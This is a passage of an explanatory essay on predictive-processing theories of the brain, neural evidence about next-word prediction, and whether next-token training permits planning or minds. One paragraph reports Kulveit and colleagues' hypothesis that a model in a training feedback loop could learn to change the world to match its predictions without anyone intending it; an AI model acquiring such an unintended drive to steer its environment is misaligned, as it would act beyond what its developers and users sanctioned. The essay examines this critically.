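Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model:

surprise = −log P(sensation | model)

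Surprise is the negative natural log of a sensation's probability, which is the same form as a language model's loss on a single token. If a person's model assigns a low probability of 0.01 to spending days in the dark without food, the surprise is 4.6. An animal that evolved to live in caves might assign darkness a probability of 0.9, for a surprise of only 0.1. Sensations in a dark room are steady for both, but the person leaves because only the cave animal expects them.

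People still raise this objection. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's claim that the point of perception and action cannot be just to reduce surprise, and gives much the same reply as Friston. Some defenders have said instead that people leave the room because they optimistically expect to find something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024), although sympathetic to the theory, rejects this reply because someone who went into a dark room expecting to be there would be fulfilling her expectations too, so optimism doesn't explain why anyone would leave.

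Friston's reply means the theory no longer implies that everyone should sit in the dark. But it doesn't explain why people leave dark rooms unless there is some reason, other than their leaving, to think their models make darkness improbable.

### Can the theory fit any behaviour?

Thornton presses this point in the conversation with an example. Someone who arrives at a football match and sees the players running around the edge of the pitch may conclude that it is an athletics meeting, and then nothing they see is surprising. Thornton argues that the theory becomes true by definition if it allows any interpretation, and faces the dark-room problem again if it allows none. Friston accepts that there is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the organisms that survive are the ones fit to survive.

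Suppose the arm in the elbow example stops at 70 degrees. A defender of the theory can say that the brain must have predicted 70. Friston and Parr cite mathematical results that are widely taken to show that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. They consider this useful in psychiatry, where it leads researchers to ask which beliefs would make a patient's behaviour reasonable. But if every possible behaviour fits some set of beliefs, finding beliefs that fit one behaviour is not evidence for the theory.

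Optimal feedback control faces a similar danger, because a researcher could invent a cost function for almost any movement. In the experiment with the two hands, the researcher reduced this danger by fitting the weights in the cost function to undisturbed movements, then using them to predict how people would respond to the force. Active inference can pass the same kind of test if researchers estimate someone's predictions from one set of observations and use them to forecast another.

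Friston and Parr also distinguish the general principle from specific theories of how the brain carries it out, and some of those theories have made risky predictions. One was that signals travelling up the visual hierarchy have higher frequencies than signals travelling down, and another was that separate groups of neurons send the two kinds of signal. Friston and Parr report that experiments have since confirmed both predictions, and that researchers are beginning to find individual neurons that signal prediction errors. These results are stronger evidence for an account of how the cortex processes sensations than for the claim that the motor cortex sends predictions instead of commands. The results also can't confirm the general principle, because Friston and Parr apply it to any system that keeps to characteristic states, whatever its mechanism.

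### How much a predicting brain could represent

Defenders of the theory think a system can learn a great deal by reducing prediction errors. In the hierarchy that Adams and colleagues describe, the brain uses the meaning of a phrase to predict words, words to predict letters, and letters to predict the lines and edges that reach the eye. To predict those lines and edges well, it has to represent their causes at the higher levels. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) claim more generally that minimising prediction error is enough for learning complex representations of the world, abstractions and behaviour, provided the system has enough capacity. They apply this claim to language models as well as brains.

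Part of the case is mathematical. A sensation is less surprising when the model gives it a higher probability, so reducing average surprise improves the model's fit to what the senses receive. Friston also cites Conant and Ashby's (1970) theorem from cybernetics that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But these results put few constraints on how rich the model has to be. In the conversation about the dark room, Friston counts viruses among the organisms that are models of their surroundings, even though a virus does not represent distant events such as a journey next month.

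Whether real brains acquire their rich representations by reducing prediction errors is an empirical question. People have such representations, but evolution, rewards and teaching may have helped produce them in ways that the principle doesn't specify. In the conversation, Clark, who is sympathetic to the theory, accepts that the principle may constrain how minds develop, but thinks that only research can show how much of the human mind it explains directly. The condition about capacity also doesn't guarantee that a system able to hold a good model would ever find one. Friston and Parr describe finding the right structure for a model, including which variables it should contain, as a challenging problem that neuroscientists are still working on.

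## Does the brain predict the next word?

Forward models predict how a movement will feel, but a language model has no body to move. Language allows a closer comparison because a person and a model can take in the same story one word at a time. If the brain also predicts the next word and learns from its errors, then brains and language models share an objective, at least for language. To test this, researchers record brain activity in people listening to stories and compare it with the activity inside language models.

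### Better predictors fit the brain better

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared 43 neural networks with brain recordings of people reading text or listening to stories. According to Scientific American's *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes Ne-*, the networks that were best at predicting the next word were also best at predicting brain activity and reading times. This was not true of networks that were best at other language tasks. The match was closest for single sentences and short paragraphs, and much worse for longer texts. Fedorenko suggested that brains and these models may share the objective of forming representations that are useful for prediction.

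Comparisons of this kind usually rely on an encoding model. The researchers run a text through a network and take the network's activity for each word, which is a list of numbers called an embedding (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). Linear regression then finds the weights that best turn these numbers into the signal at one place in the brain:

predicted signal = *w*1 × *e*1 + *w*2 × *e*2 + … + *w*768 × *e*768

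The researchers fit the weights on one part of the story and test them on another. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual signal, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

A high score shows that the network and the brain contain some of the same information, but not why either has it. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, by Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth (2024), offers a different explanation for the match. A network that learns to predict words discovers many features of language, and the brain may need the same features for other purposes. For example, a network may track whether a subject is singular or plural because this helps it predict the verb, while a listener's brain may track it to work out who did what. The regression would find a match, although only the network used the information for prediction. The ranking of the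 43 networks doesn't rule this out, since the best predictors may have discovered the most features.

### Signs of a word before anyone says it

A trace of a word in the brain before the listener hears it would be more direct evidence. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) looked for such traces with electrodes placed directly on or in the brain, a method called electrocorticography. Nine patients with epilepsy, with 1,330 electrodes between them, listened to a 30-minute podcast.

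Goldstein and colleagues used each word's embedding to predict listeners' brain activity at many moments before and after the word began. If a listener's brain activates "ducks" before the speaker says it, the embedding of "ducks" should help predict brain activity while the speaker is still saying the preceding word, "the". The researchers found that embeddings predicted activity better than chance as early as two seconds before a word began. The effect was stronger for words that were easy to predict from the context, as expected if the brain activated those words more strongly in advance.

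They also tested whether the early signal appeared only because neighbouring words resemble each other. In one test, they replaced each word's embedding with a fixed list of random numbers and removed every repeated pair of words from the story. In another, they removed from each embedding the information it shared with its neighbours. The early signal remained in both tests.

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested whether the brain predicts beyond the next word. They analysed functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings, which measure changes in blood flow that follow neural activity, from 304 people listening to short stories. Embeddings of the current and upcoming words together predicted brain activity better than the embedding of the current word alone. Frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than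 areas lower in the hierarchy. They proposed that the brain continuously predicts over several timescales, whereas language models learn to predict only nearby words.

### How "Holmes" can predict "Sherlock"

Both results depend on using a later word to predict earlier brain activity. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025) argue that this can work even if the brain predicts nothing, because nearby words are often related, as in the name "Sherlock Holmes".

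Suppose a listener's brain represents only the word it is hearing, and one sensor reads 1 during "Sherlock" and 0 during every other word. In the story, "Sherlock" comes before 60% of the occurrences of "Holmes" and before no other word. A researcher fits a regression that uses each word to predict the sensor's reading one word earlier. It predicts 0.6 for "Holmes" and 0 for everything else. If one word in a hundred is "Holmes", these predictions have a correlation of 0.77 with the actual readings. The correlation arises because "Sherlock" often comes before "Holmes", so the later word helps predict the brain's response to the earlier one. The researcher could mistake this for evidence that the brain activated "Holmes" early.

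The same reasoning can explain why the effect is stronger for predictable words. A word is easy to predict when it is strongly associated with the words before it, and that association also makes the earlier words easier to infer from it. "Said" can follow almost any name, so it gives the regression much less information about the words before it than "Holmes" does.

To test whether this happens with real stories, Schönmann and colleagues used passive controls, their term for systems that contain the story but cannot predict. The main one was the sound of the speech, described by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. They ran the usual analysis on these measurements instead of brain activity. A word's embedding predicted the sound that came before the word, and predicted it better when the word was predictable. They found the same two effects when they used fixed lists of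 numbers that stood for the words. Neither a sound recording nor a list of numbers can predict anything, so the two effects alone cannot show that a brain does.

They also analysed brain recordings made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of neural activity from outside the head. Three people had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, a total of 85,719 words. Both effects appeared in all three listeners, but they were small. After a word began, the correlation at the best site in each brain peaked between 0.10 and 0.19, which corresponds to 1% to 3.5% of the variation in the signal. Before a word began, the correlation was only 0.004, 0.006 and 0.011 higher for predictable words than for unpredictable ones in the three listeners, which are gains of 17%, 25% and 46%.

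A second set of recordings came from 27 people who listened to computer-generated speech, which the experimenters had altered to weaken the links between neighbouring sounds. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain activity and the sound, as one would expect if the brain signal merely reflected the structure of the speech. But each of these listeners heard less than a tenth as many words as the three in the other group, so the effect may also have been too small to detect.

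Goldstein and colleagues' checks do not solve the problem. Schönmann and colleagues removed from each embedding everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word. The corrected embeddings no longer predicted earlier embeddings, but they still predicted earlier sounds. The corrected embedding for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so a regression from embeddings to sound can still learn that the sound of "Sherlock" tends to come before it. Removing repeated word pairs did not help either. When Schönmann and colleagues analysed the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used, they found both effects in its sound too.

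In the reviews that *eLife* published with the paper, one reviewer asked whether prediction simply means picking up on the regularities of language, since people learn from statistics too. Schönmann and colleagues replied that representing a stimulus is different from generating a prediction about what comes next. This seems right, because a recording of a story contains every regularity in the story but does not predict any of it. Another reviewer pointed out that the regularities could explain the early signal, but not necessarily all of it. The researchers agreed that they had not shown that the brain never activates words in advance. They were asking what should count as evidence that it does.

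They propose that early brain activity should count as evidence of prediction only if it contains more information about the next word than a passive control does. The brain recordings they analysed don't meet this standard. This is weak evidence against prediction, because brain recordings are noisier than a sound file. Recordings from a brain that did predict could still contain less information about the next word than the sound it was hearing.

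In a commentary on the paper in *Language Models* (2026), Antonello calls the apparent prediction a "mirage". Antonello, who had already questioned with Huth whether such matches show prediction, stresses that encoding studies show only correlations and calls for experiments that test causes. Such experiments are far harder to do on a human brain than on a language model. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025), a later paper from Goldstein's group, still lists next-word prediction among the principles for which researchers have begun to find counterparts in the brain.

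### The same word before and after it begins

If the brain activates "Holmes" in advance, its activity just before the word might resemble its activity just after. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested this on the MEG recordings from the same three listeners and electrode recordings from Goldstein's nine patients. They first confirmed that embeddings predicted brain activity up to a second before a word began.

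They then fitted the regression at one moment and tested it at another. A word's embedding predicts brain activity best about 300 milliseconds after the word begins. If the brain had activated the word earlier in the same form, the weights fitted at that moment should also predict activity before the word begins. They did so only for roughly the last 400 milliseconds before it. Most of the early signal therefore cannot be an advance copy of the activity that the word evokes.

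The last 400 milliseconds are harder to interpret. In these recordings a new word began about every quarter of a second, so this is when one would expect a listener to activate the next word. When Azizpour and colleagues removed from the earlier activity everything that correlated with the later activity, the overlap disappeared, while most of the early signal remained. But this procedure would also have removed any genuine advance activation, so the result does not rule it out.

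Azizpour and colleagues also repeated Caucheteux and colleagues' analysis. Adding the embedding of the next word improved the predictions of brain activity only once the listener had heard that word. Adding the embeddings of earlier words helped even after the current word had begun. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the fMRI result differed because of timing. Blood flow changes slowly, and Caucheteux and colleagues had averaged the embeddings of all the words within each scan of about 1.5 seconds. The fMRI signal may therefore reflect expectations about the general course of a story rather than about particular words.

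The *eLife* editors called these findings valuable but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer objected that a prediction need not resemble the activity it predicts. The brain could represent the next word in a more abstract form, or as a set of probabilities, and switch to a different form when the word arrives. Azizpour and colleagues replied that their second test covers this possibility, because it should detect the next word in any form that can be decoded with linear regression. That answers much of the objection, but the brain could use a form that can't be decoded this way, or its signal could be too faint for MEG to detect.

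Another reviewer worried about the choice of words, because the researchers had left out every word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens, which favours short, common words. The researchers had also given the model only 50 tokens of context, while a listener following a long story may have much more to base a prediction on. They promised to repeat the analysis with the omitted words and longer contexts, and to add significance tests.

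The two critical papers are also less independent than they seem, because they share an author, Jakub Szewczyk, and both rely heavily on recordings of the same three people. They still disagreed on one point. The early signal remained after Azizpour and colleagues made their corrections, and they originally took this as a sign that regularities in the story could not explain it. Schönmann and colleagues, however, had shown that corrections of this kind are not enough. In their reply to the reviewers, Azizpour and colleagues accepted that the remaining regularities might explain what was left of the signal.

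### Prediction inside a phrase

In another study, researchers at the Ernst Strüngmann Institute, New York University and Zhejiang University examined when the brain predicts words (summarised in ESI, 2026). Because working memory is limited, they reasoned that predicting every word as accurately as possible may take up too much of it. They proposed that the brain groups words into constituents, which are phrases that can contain smaller phrases, and predicts better within a constituent than across its boundary.

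In "The old man fed the ducks", the first three words form a constituent. The listener can expect a noun after "the old" because the phrase is incomplete, but once "man" completes it, the sentence could go on in many ways. Experiments on brain activity and behaviour supported the proposal, and the researchers conclude that the brain balances the accuracy of its predictions against the effort of making them.

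ESI presents this as evidence that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine. The finding concerns where the brain's predictions about words are accurate, so it doesn't show that the brain makes none. Words inside a phrase are often easier for a language model to predict too, so the difference in accuracy is evidence about the brain only if it exceeds the difference in how predictable the text is. If it does, it counts against the simplest version of the shared objective. The next-token loss weights every token equally and has no penalty for effort, whereas on this account the brain predicts less accurately at some points to save resources.

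### What listeners' responses establish

The firmest evidence comes from how people respond to a word after they read or hear it. Researchers measure how unexpected the word was by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. A language model's loss on one token is calculated the same way, and researchers now usually take the probability from a language model. *What's Surprising About Surprisal* (2025) describes surprisal as a very robust predictor of behaviour and brain activity. People read words with higher surprisal more slowly, and several kinds of brain rhythm vary with surprisal.

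Reading time appears to increase linearly with a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. If so, halving a word's probability should slow a reader by about the same amount whether it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.01 to 0.005, although the second fall is only half a percentage point. Readers would therefore be sensitive to differences even among words they would almost never guess.

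This sensitivity does not require the brain to activate words in advance. Suppose a text reads "Someone who handles financial records is an astronaut". A reader may slow down at "astronaut" because her brain had already activated "accountant". Or her brain may not have activated any particular word in advance, and "astronaut" may be harder to fit into the sentence once she has read it. The linguist John Hale, who introduced surprisal in 2001, meant it to measure the second kind of difficulty. Azizpour and colleagues point out that the N400, a brain response that is larger for unexpected words, can reflect either process.

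Some evidence does suggest that the brain activates words in advance. Azizpour and colleagues describe experiments by Lin Wang and others in which brain activity just before a highly predictable noun differed depending on whether the noun would refer to something living. But the experimenters left a one-second pause before the noun, which may have encouraged people to guess in a way they normally wouldn't. In ordinary conversation, people answer each other with hardly any gap, so they must anticipate something about how the other person's sentence will end. They could be predicting its general content or length without activating each word.

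A response to surprisal also doesn't show that the brain learns language by reducing surprisal, as a language model does. The brain could respond strongly to unexpected words because they carry the most information and take the most work to interpret, but learn mainly from whether it understood what the speaker meant.

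## How far the comparison between tokens and movements holds

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain predicts each coming word and whether it moves the body by prediction. Only one version of the parity argument depends on how those disputes turn out, the one that starts from the theory that brains learn by predicting. The other starts from a description that fits anyone who moves, however their brain works.

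### The two versions

The neuroscience version goes as follows:

1. A brain learns by predicting its next signals and reducing the errors.
2. People, who have such brains, can plan.
3. So learning to predict the next signal does not by itself stop a system from planning.

Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten, although he calls the brain's predictions a "very close (not exact)" analogue of next-token prediction. In his example, a child learns addition partly because she needs it to correctly predict the next word when her teacher says "three plus three is". He admits this is an oversimplification.

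People can plan, so the argument depends on its first premise. There is good evidence that brains predict, but if rewards and inborn preferences also shape them, those may be what makes planning possible. Even active inference, the theory most favourable to the premise, requires preferences that the brain doesn't revise when they turn out wrong. The neuroscience version of the argument therefore shows that learning by prediction is compatible with planning, but not that prediction alone is enough. For current assistants, showing compatibility may be enough, because they have also learned from rewards.

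The description version needs no theory of the brain:

1. An observer can describe any person as producing one muscle signal after another, each with a probability that depends on what came before.
2. People can plan.
3. So a system can fit this description and still plan.

Some people object that nobody calls a football coach an action predictor. A coach uses predictions to pick the next play, for example about how the defence will react, but picking the play isn't itself a prediction, because there is no right answer to guess. The word "predictor" fits a model in pretraining better, because the training text contains a right answer.

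One reply is that the premise is only about what an observer can say. An analyst for the other team may put the probability that the next play is a pass at 70%, and that may be the right figure however carefully the coach plans. We don't call the coach an action predictor, because the label would leave out everything that explains the choice of play. People who dislike the label "next-token predictor" object to it for the same reason.

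The objection does show that the description version only counters the argument that a model can't plan because it outputs one token at a time. It doesn't counter the argument that a model can't plan because developers trained it to match existing text, since nobody trained the coach that way. To address that second argument, we have to look at how learning from text differs from the way an animal learns.

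### Is a token like a sensation or like a movement?

Alexander compares tokens with sensory data, while Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, compares them with actions. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that next-token prediction already means predicting what comes next and learning from the surprise. Sutton replies that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

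During pretraining, the next token is like a sensation, because it comes from outside the model, which can only predict it. During generation, the token is like a movement, because the same kind of prediction determines what the system writes, as a motor signal determines what an arm does. The token then becomes part of the model's input.

A model writing text looks rather like a brain moving an arm in active inference, where the arm bends because the brain predicts that it is bent. But the arm can hit a table, and then the sensation will differ from the prediction. The token a model gets back as input is always exactly the one the software sampled. The model can learn that it was wrong about something outside the text only if a user, a program or another source replies.

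A model's outputs and inputs form a single stream, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to delusions of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. The comparison is weaker for chat assistants, which receive markers that separate the user's turns from their own. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, see the mixing of inputs and outputs as a design flaw. In their theory of the cortex, each area has one function that chooses an action and another that predicts the next state from the present state and a copy of that action. They cite recordings from mice in which activity in almost every part of the cortex, including the sensory areas, reflected an upcoming movement.

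Rao and colleagues want AI developers to build in the same separation, and report that it helped a predictive model transfer from one task to another. This is some evidence that separate networks learn more easily, but it doesn't show that a single network can't represent both its possible actions and their consequences.

### Learning from text that stays the same

An animal's movements change what it senses next, while the text in pretraining stays the same whatever the model predicts. Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, considers this the crucial difference. He gives the example of learning that treading on his cat's tail leads to wailing and scratching. He also sees the cat whenever he sees his furniture, but neither causes the other. To act, an animal needs to know which regularities are causal, and it can find out by intervening. A language model learns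 from what he calls a "verbal fossil trail" of other people's actions. He compares the model to someone who has a library of every past experiment but cannot carry out a new one.

The library can record that two events occur together without showing whether one causes the other. Suppose a diary records every evening whether the hall light was on and whether the cat was noisy. On half the evenings both were true, and on the other half neither was. The light may wake the cat, or the owner may cause both by coming home. Either way, a predictor given "the light was on" can predict with certainty that the cat was noisy. Then someone switches the light on by remote control on ten evenings picked at random. If the light wakes the cat, it will be noisy on all ten. If the owner's return causes the noise, the cat will be noisy on about five.

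But the diary could also contain the sentence "I left the light on while I was away, and the neighbours heard nothing". A reader would then learn the result without doing the experiment. Text contains many such reports, and someone who learns only from text can use them. If nobody has done the relevant experiment and recorded the result, reading can't decide between the two explanations. A network could represent either explanation equally well, but it would lack the evidence to learn which is right.

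*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) argues that living things constantly test their models by acting, and that this testing is essential to genuine understanding. Two of its authors, Clark and Friston, did the most to popularise the idea of the predicting brain, yet they doubt that prediction from text is enough. A related article, *Shared worlds, shared minds*, points out that even perception is active, because almost every sensation follows a movement, such as a shift of the eyes.

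Kulveit and colleagues reply that passivity is a matter of degree. People publish a model's text, carry out its plans and feed its output into other software, so its tokens affect the world. In 2023 they thought the main gap was in the feedback from the world to the model, because little of what a model caused came back to it through training. They expected this gap to close in one of three ways, listed here from the loosest feedback loop to the tightest: a model's text gets into its successor's training data, developers train the successor on conversations with users, or the model learns continuously from the responses it gets. They predicted that a model in such a loop would learn to change the world to match its predictions, even if nobody intended it to.

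Ordinary next-token training doesn't seem to provide a mechanism for developing a drive to make later text more predictable. Suppose a model's writing makes the web more uniform, which lowers its successor's loss. Gradient descent adjusts the successor's weights to fit that text, but it doesn't reinforce the earlier model's weights for having made the text easier to predict. For the drive to develop, something would have to reward or select models for their effects on later data, which reinforcement learning could do.

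### Sutton's argument that prediction supplies no goal

Animals have to find food and water, so some outcomes matter to them, whether expected or not. Clark notes that people feel thirst well before their bodies run short of water. The feeling is a prediction, and it matters because ignoring it could be fatal. The next-token loss has no equivalent. When a model predicts a story about a shipwreck, its loss is calculated the same way whether everyone drowns or everyone survives.

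Sutton builds his case against language models on this difference. He uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggests that a language model's goal is next-token prediction, Sutton answers, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He argues that without a goal, there is no right thing to say. A system that learns from reward can find out whether an action was good, while a model that imitates people learns only what a person did in a given situation.

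Sutton also denies that such a model has learned how the world works. In his view, it can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. The two overlap, because what people write often depends on what happened, as in the results section of a scientific paper. Sutton adds that an unexpected reply will not surprise a model in use, in the sense that the reply doesn't change it. That is true of the model's weights, but Patel points out that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its approach is failing and start again, which is a change within the text it is writing.

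The argument about goals is stronger, because a predictor need not share the goals of the people whose words it predicts. But how much this limits planning depends on the level. Neither latent planning nor comparing futures to predict someone else's choice requires a system to want anything. Only intention clearly requires the system to have a goal of its own and stick to it.

Patel thinks Sutton draws the line too sharply. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, he describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one token long. There is something to this mathematically. Suppose a model draws a token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of the correct token, then on average

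update from the reward = *p* × update from the next-token loss

Training on prediction and training on a reward for the correct token push the weights in the same direction, but when the model gives that token a probability of 0.05, the reward's push is only a twentieth as strong. If an attempt ends after one token, the choice of token can't affect anything that follows, so the comparison doesn't answer Sutton's objection that the model doesn't influence what comes next.

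Patel's second reply is more damaging to Sutton's conclusion. Developers have used rewards to train language models that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel argues that this training would have failed if the models had not first learned from human text. Sutton concedes that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case. One can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions, he argues, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

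### Learning on the job, and learning in one body

An animal keeps learning all its life, while developers usually fix a model's weights before people use it. Sutton considers fixed weights a basic defect. He argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a new employee in advance what each client likes. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he now credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence.

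Patel agrees that the gap is real. If a model gets a single pass or fail at the end of a task, it learns at most one bit (the information in one yes-or-no answer) from an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long. An animal would also learn from everything it observed along the way. But a model can use what it has read within the same text, and Patel suspects that developers could extend this to longer periods.

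Fixed weights limit what a model can learn after training, but they don't prevent it from planning with what it knows. A chess player who forgot each game as soon as it ended could still compare moves while playing, although she would never improve.

The last difference is that a language model has no body. Rao and colleagues imagine a language model that has to buy ripe avocados. It can write "This avocado is soft", but it has never pressed one, and they conclude that it has only a superficial understanding of softness. Text may never convey how softness feels, which may limit what a model trained on text alone can represent. But text does convey a lot about what soft things do. People who are blind from birth learn many facts about colours from others, including which colours look alike, and can use them to plan what to wear. A model needs touch even less to choose a rhyme or an article.

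A body also gives an animal a single point of view. Kulveit and colleagues ask the reader to imagine hearing nothing but other people's conversations, with the year and the speakers changing every few minutes. Someone draws a sword and shouts "Heretics must die!", and the listener has to consider whether this is a medieval war, a fantasy novel or a video game. They suggest that a system with such input would likely treat invented worlds much like the real one, and that this explains some of the false statements that models present as fact. They propose that developers present training texts in a more stable context. If that worked, it would show that the difficulty comes from how the data is arranged rather than from prediction itself.

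### What changes when a model's own words earn rewards

Generation feeds a model's words back to it, but it teaches the model nothing unless something also adjusts the weights, as reinforcement learning does.

Suppose a model begins a rhyming line with one of two openings, A and B. Each has a probability of 0.5, because poets in the training text use them equally often. After A the model manages to finish with a good rhyme 90% of the time, and after B only 40%. Pretraining gives it no reason to prefer A, since poets don't. Now the model writes its own lines, and a scorer gives 1 for a good rhyme and 0 for anything else. The average score is 0.65. A common kind of reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of every token in a line in proportion to

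advantage = score of the line − average score

The average advantage is 0.25 for lines with opening A and −0.25 for lines with opening B. Opening A therefore becomes more probable because of what the model can write after it. This is the influence on later input that Sutton and Clark find missing in pretraining, though it extends only to the model's own text and whatever the scorer responds to.

The tokens' influence extends further when the model acts through other software. Rao and colleagues mention systems in which some tokens are commands, which they call "pseudo-actions", and the model reads the results before it continues. They also point out that training a model on rewards makes it less faithful to the text it learned from. Whether the commands are real actions matters less to the question of planning than whether their results can contradict what the model expected, as a program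 crash can.

Rewarding a model doesn't necessarily teach it to look ahead. In the example, the model might learn a habit of starting with A, as a commuter can drive a good route without thinking about where it leads. To find out whether the model looks ahead, a researcher would have to change its representation of the rhyme and see whether the opening changes.

*How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) uses a task called parity to study what rewards add to next-token prediction. The model reads a string of binary digits and has to answer 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. For 1011, the answer is 1 because there are three 1s. Knowing all but one of the digits doesn't help, so a network that tries to answer at once gets no credit for partial progress. The task is easy to solve step by step, by writing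 down after each digit whether the count so far is odd, which for 1011 gives 1, 1, 0, 1.

A few examples in the training data spelled out the steps, but most gave only a short answer. When the long examples were rare, models trained only on next-token prediction needed extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task. When reinforcement learning followed, the models learned it, and their responses became longer.

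A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that after pretraining, 5% of a model's answers are long and always right, while the rest are short guesses that are right half the time. In each round of further training, developers keep only the correct answers and train the model to imitate them. This removes half the short answers and none of the long ones, so the odds of a long answer double. Long answers make up 9.5% of the total after one round and 98% after ten. The model had already learned the method from next-token training, but used it only as often as the people it imitated. This supports Patel's view that imitation can prepare a model to learn from rewards. The process also depends on the long examples not being too rare. For a simple linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that learning is efficient as long as the share of long examples does not shrink exponentially with the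 number of digits.

The result concerns planning only in a broad sense. These models learned from rewards to write out more steps, so the result provides little evidence about whether they look further ahead within a single forward pass.

### Predicting or acting

If rewards make a model favour text it can finish well, it should become worse at predicting what people write. In the rhyming example, suppose training raises the probability of opening A to 0.9. Poets still use both openings equally often, so the model's average loss on their openings rises from 0.69 to 1.20.

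Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found such a loss of predictive ability in real models. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of pretrained models, with versions that developers had trained further on human feedback. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss and rises from 2 to 3.3 in the example. On nine collections of text, the models trained on feedback were consistently worse predictors than the models they came from, even on conversations with chat assistants, the kind of text they were meant to produce. Additional next-token training on each collection did not close the gap.

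Models trained on feedback were much better than pretrained models at predicting their own text. When they continued it, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the pretrained models. On text written by people, they spread their probability over slightly more tokens than pretrained models did, so the training hadn't made them more confident on all text.

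Li and colleagues then looked for signs that the models were following an outline. They gave each model 80 short prompts and collected 100 responses to each. A model that always writes much the same thing would repeat itself even without an outline, so they adjusted the randomness of the models' word choices until both kinds of model used a similar variety of phrases overall. Even so, the model trained on feedback reused long passages. On average, the most common sequence of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of its responses to a prompt.

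Li and colleagues lined up the responses with a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. They then searched for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that occurred at the same place in at least a fifth of the responses. When asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, the model trained on feedback wrote several anchor spans in the same order, with varying text in between. The pretrained Llama 2's responses to a question about gene editing had no anchor spans. Li and colleagues call the pattern an implicit blueprint. They argue that a system has to make its own future predictable to act towards a distant goal, whereas a good predictor of other people has to remain uncertain wherever they are unpredictable.

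That is close to Bratman's account of why people commit to plans, and it is a plausible reason for the trade-off. But the anchor spans are weak evidence that the models think ahead. A customer-service agent who always uses the same script also produces fixed passages in a fixed order, and she may not have the last one in mind when she says the first.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activity of the smallest Llama 2 to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. When each model was writing its own text, the probes did better on the model trained on feedback. But that model's text was more predictable, as they note, so a probe would do better even if the model had represented nothing more about the future. The pretrained model's activity also predicted the other model's text better than the other model's activity predicted the pretrained model's text. Since the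 researchers did not change any of the activity, their probes show only the weakest of the five levels. Researchers could test for a blueprint by suppressing a model's representation of an anchor span before it appears and checking whether the words leading up to it change, as Anthropic did with "rabbit". The models are also several years old, and developers now use reinforcement learning much more heavily, so the size of the effect may be different today.

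### What follows for mind and moral status

People often say that a language model "only predicts the next token" to deny that it has a mind or could have moral status. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Many philosophers tie this to sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain.

Someone who is confident that models have no minds, only because they predict tokens, should become less confident after considering the parity argument. But the argument provides no evidence that models do have minds. The description version also applies to a traffic light, which an observer can describe as producing one signal after another, each with a probability that depends on the earlier ones. This description doesn't rule out a mind in the traffic light, but nobody would take that as a reason to believe it has one. The neuroscience version covers fewer systems, but it still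 covers a phone keyboard that learns to predict its owner's next word.

Some people think the comparison shows more than this. Alexander concludes that none of the levels he describes supports the idea that humans really think while AIs merely predict, though he leaves open whether Claude is conscious. *What is it like to be a bot?* (2024) objects that people who deny insight or meaning to language models often rely on irrelevant facts, such as how developers trained them. Kulveit and colleagues go further and expect models to become more self-aware as they observe more of the effects of their own actions. They compare a model to a person who sees only the pictures from dozens of security cameras and has to work out which of the people on the screens she is, which she could do by waving a hand. This is a good argument that acting helps a system locate itself, but a system could have that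 kind of self-knowledge without feeling anything.

Others think the comparison shows less, because it leaves out what matters about minds. Clark accepts that the brain is a prediction machine but still sees a "very large gulf" between human understanding and anything AI had achieved when he wrote. He attributes the gulf to action, bodily needs, a shared culture and people's awareness of themselves as knowing things, though he thinks none of these is obviously beyond future AI. *Large Models of What?* (2024) contrasts what language models do with human language as an activity of living bodies whose existence is always precarious. On this view, people have something at stake when they speak, unlike models.

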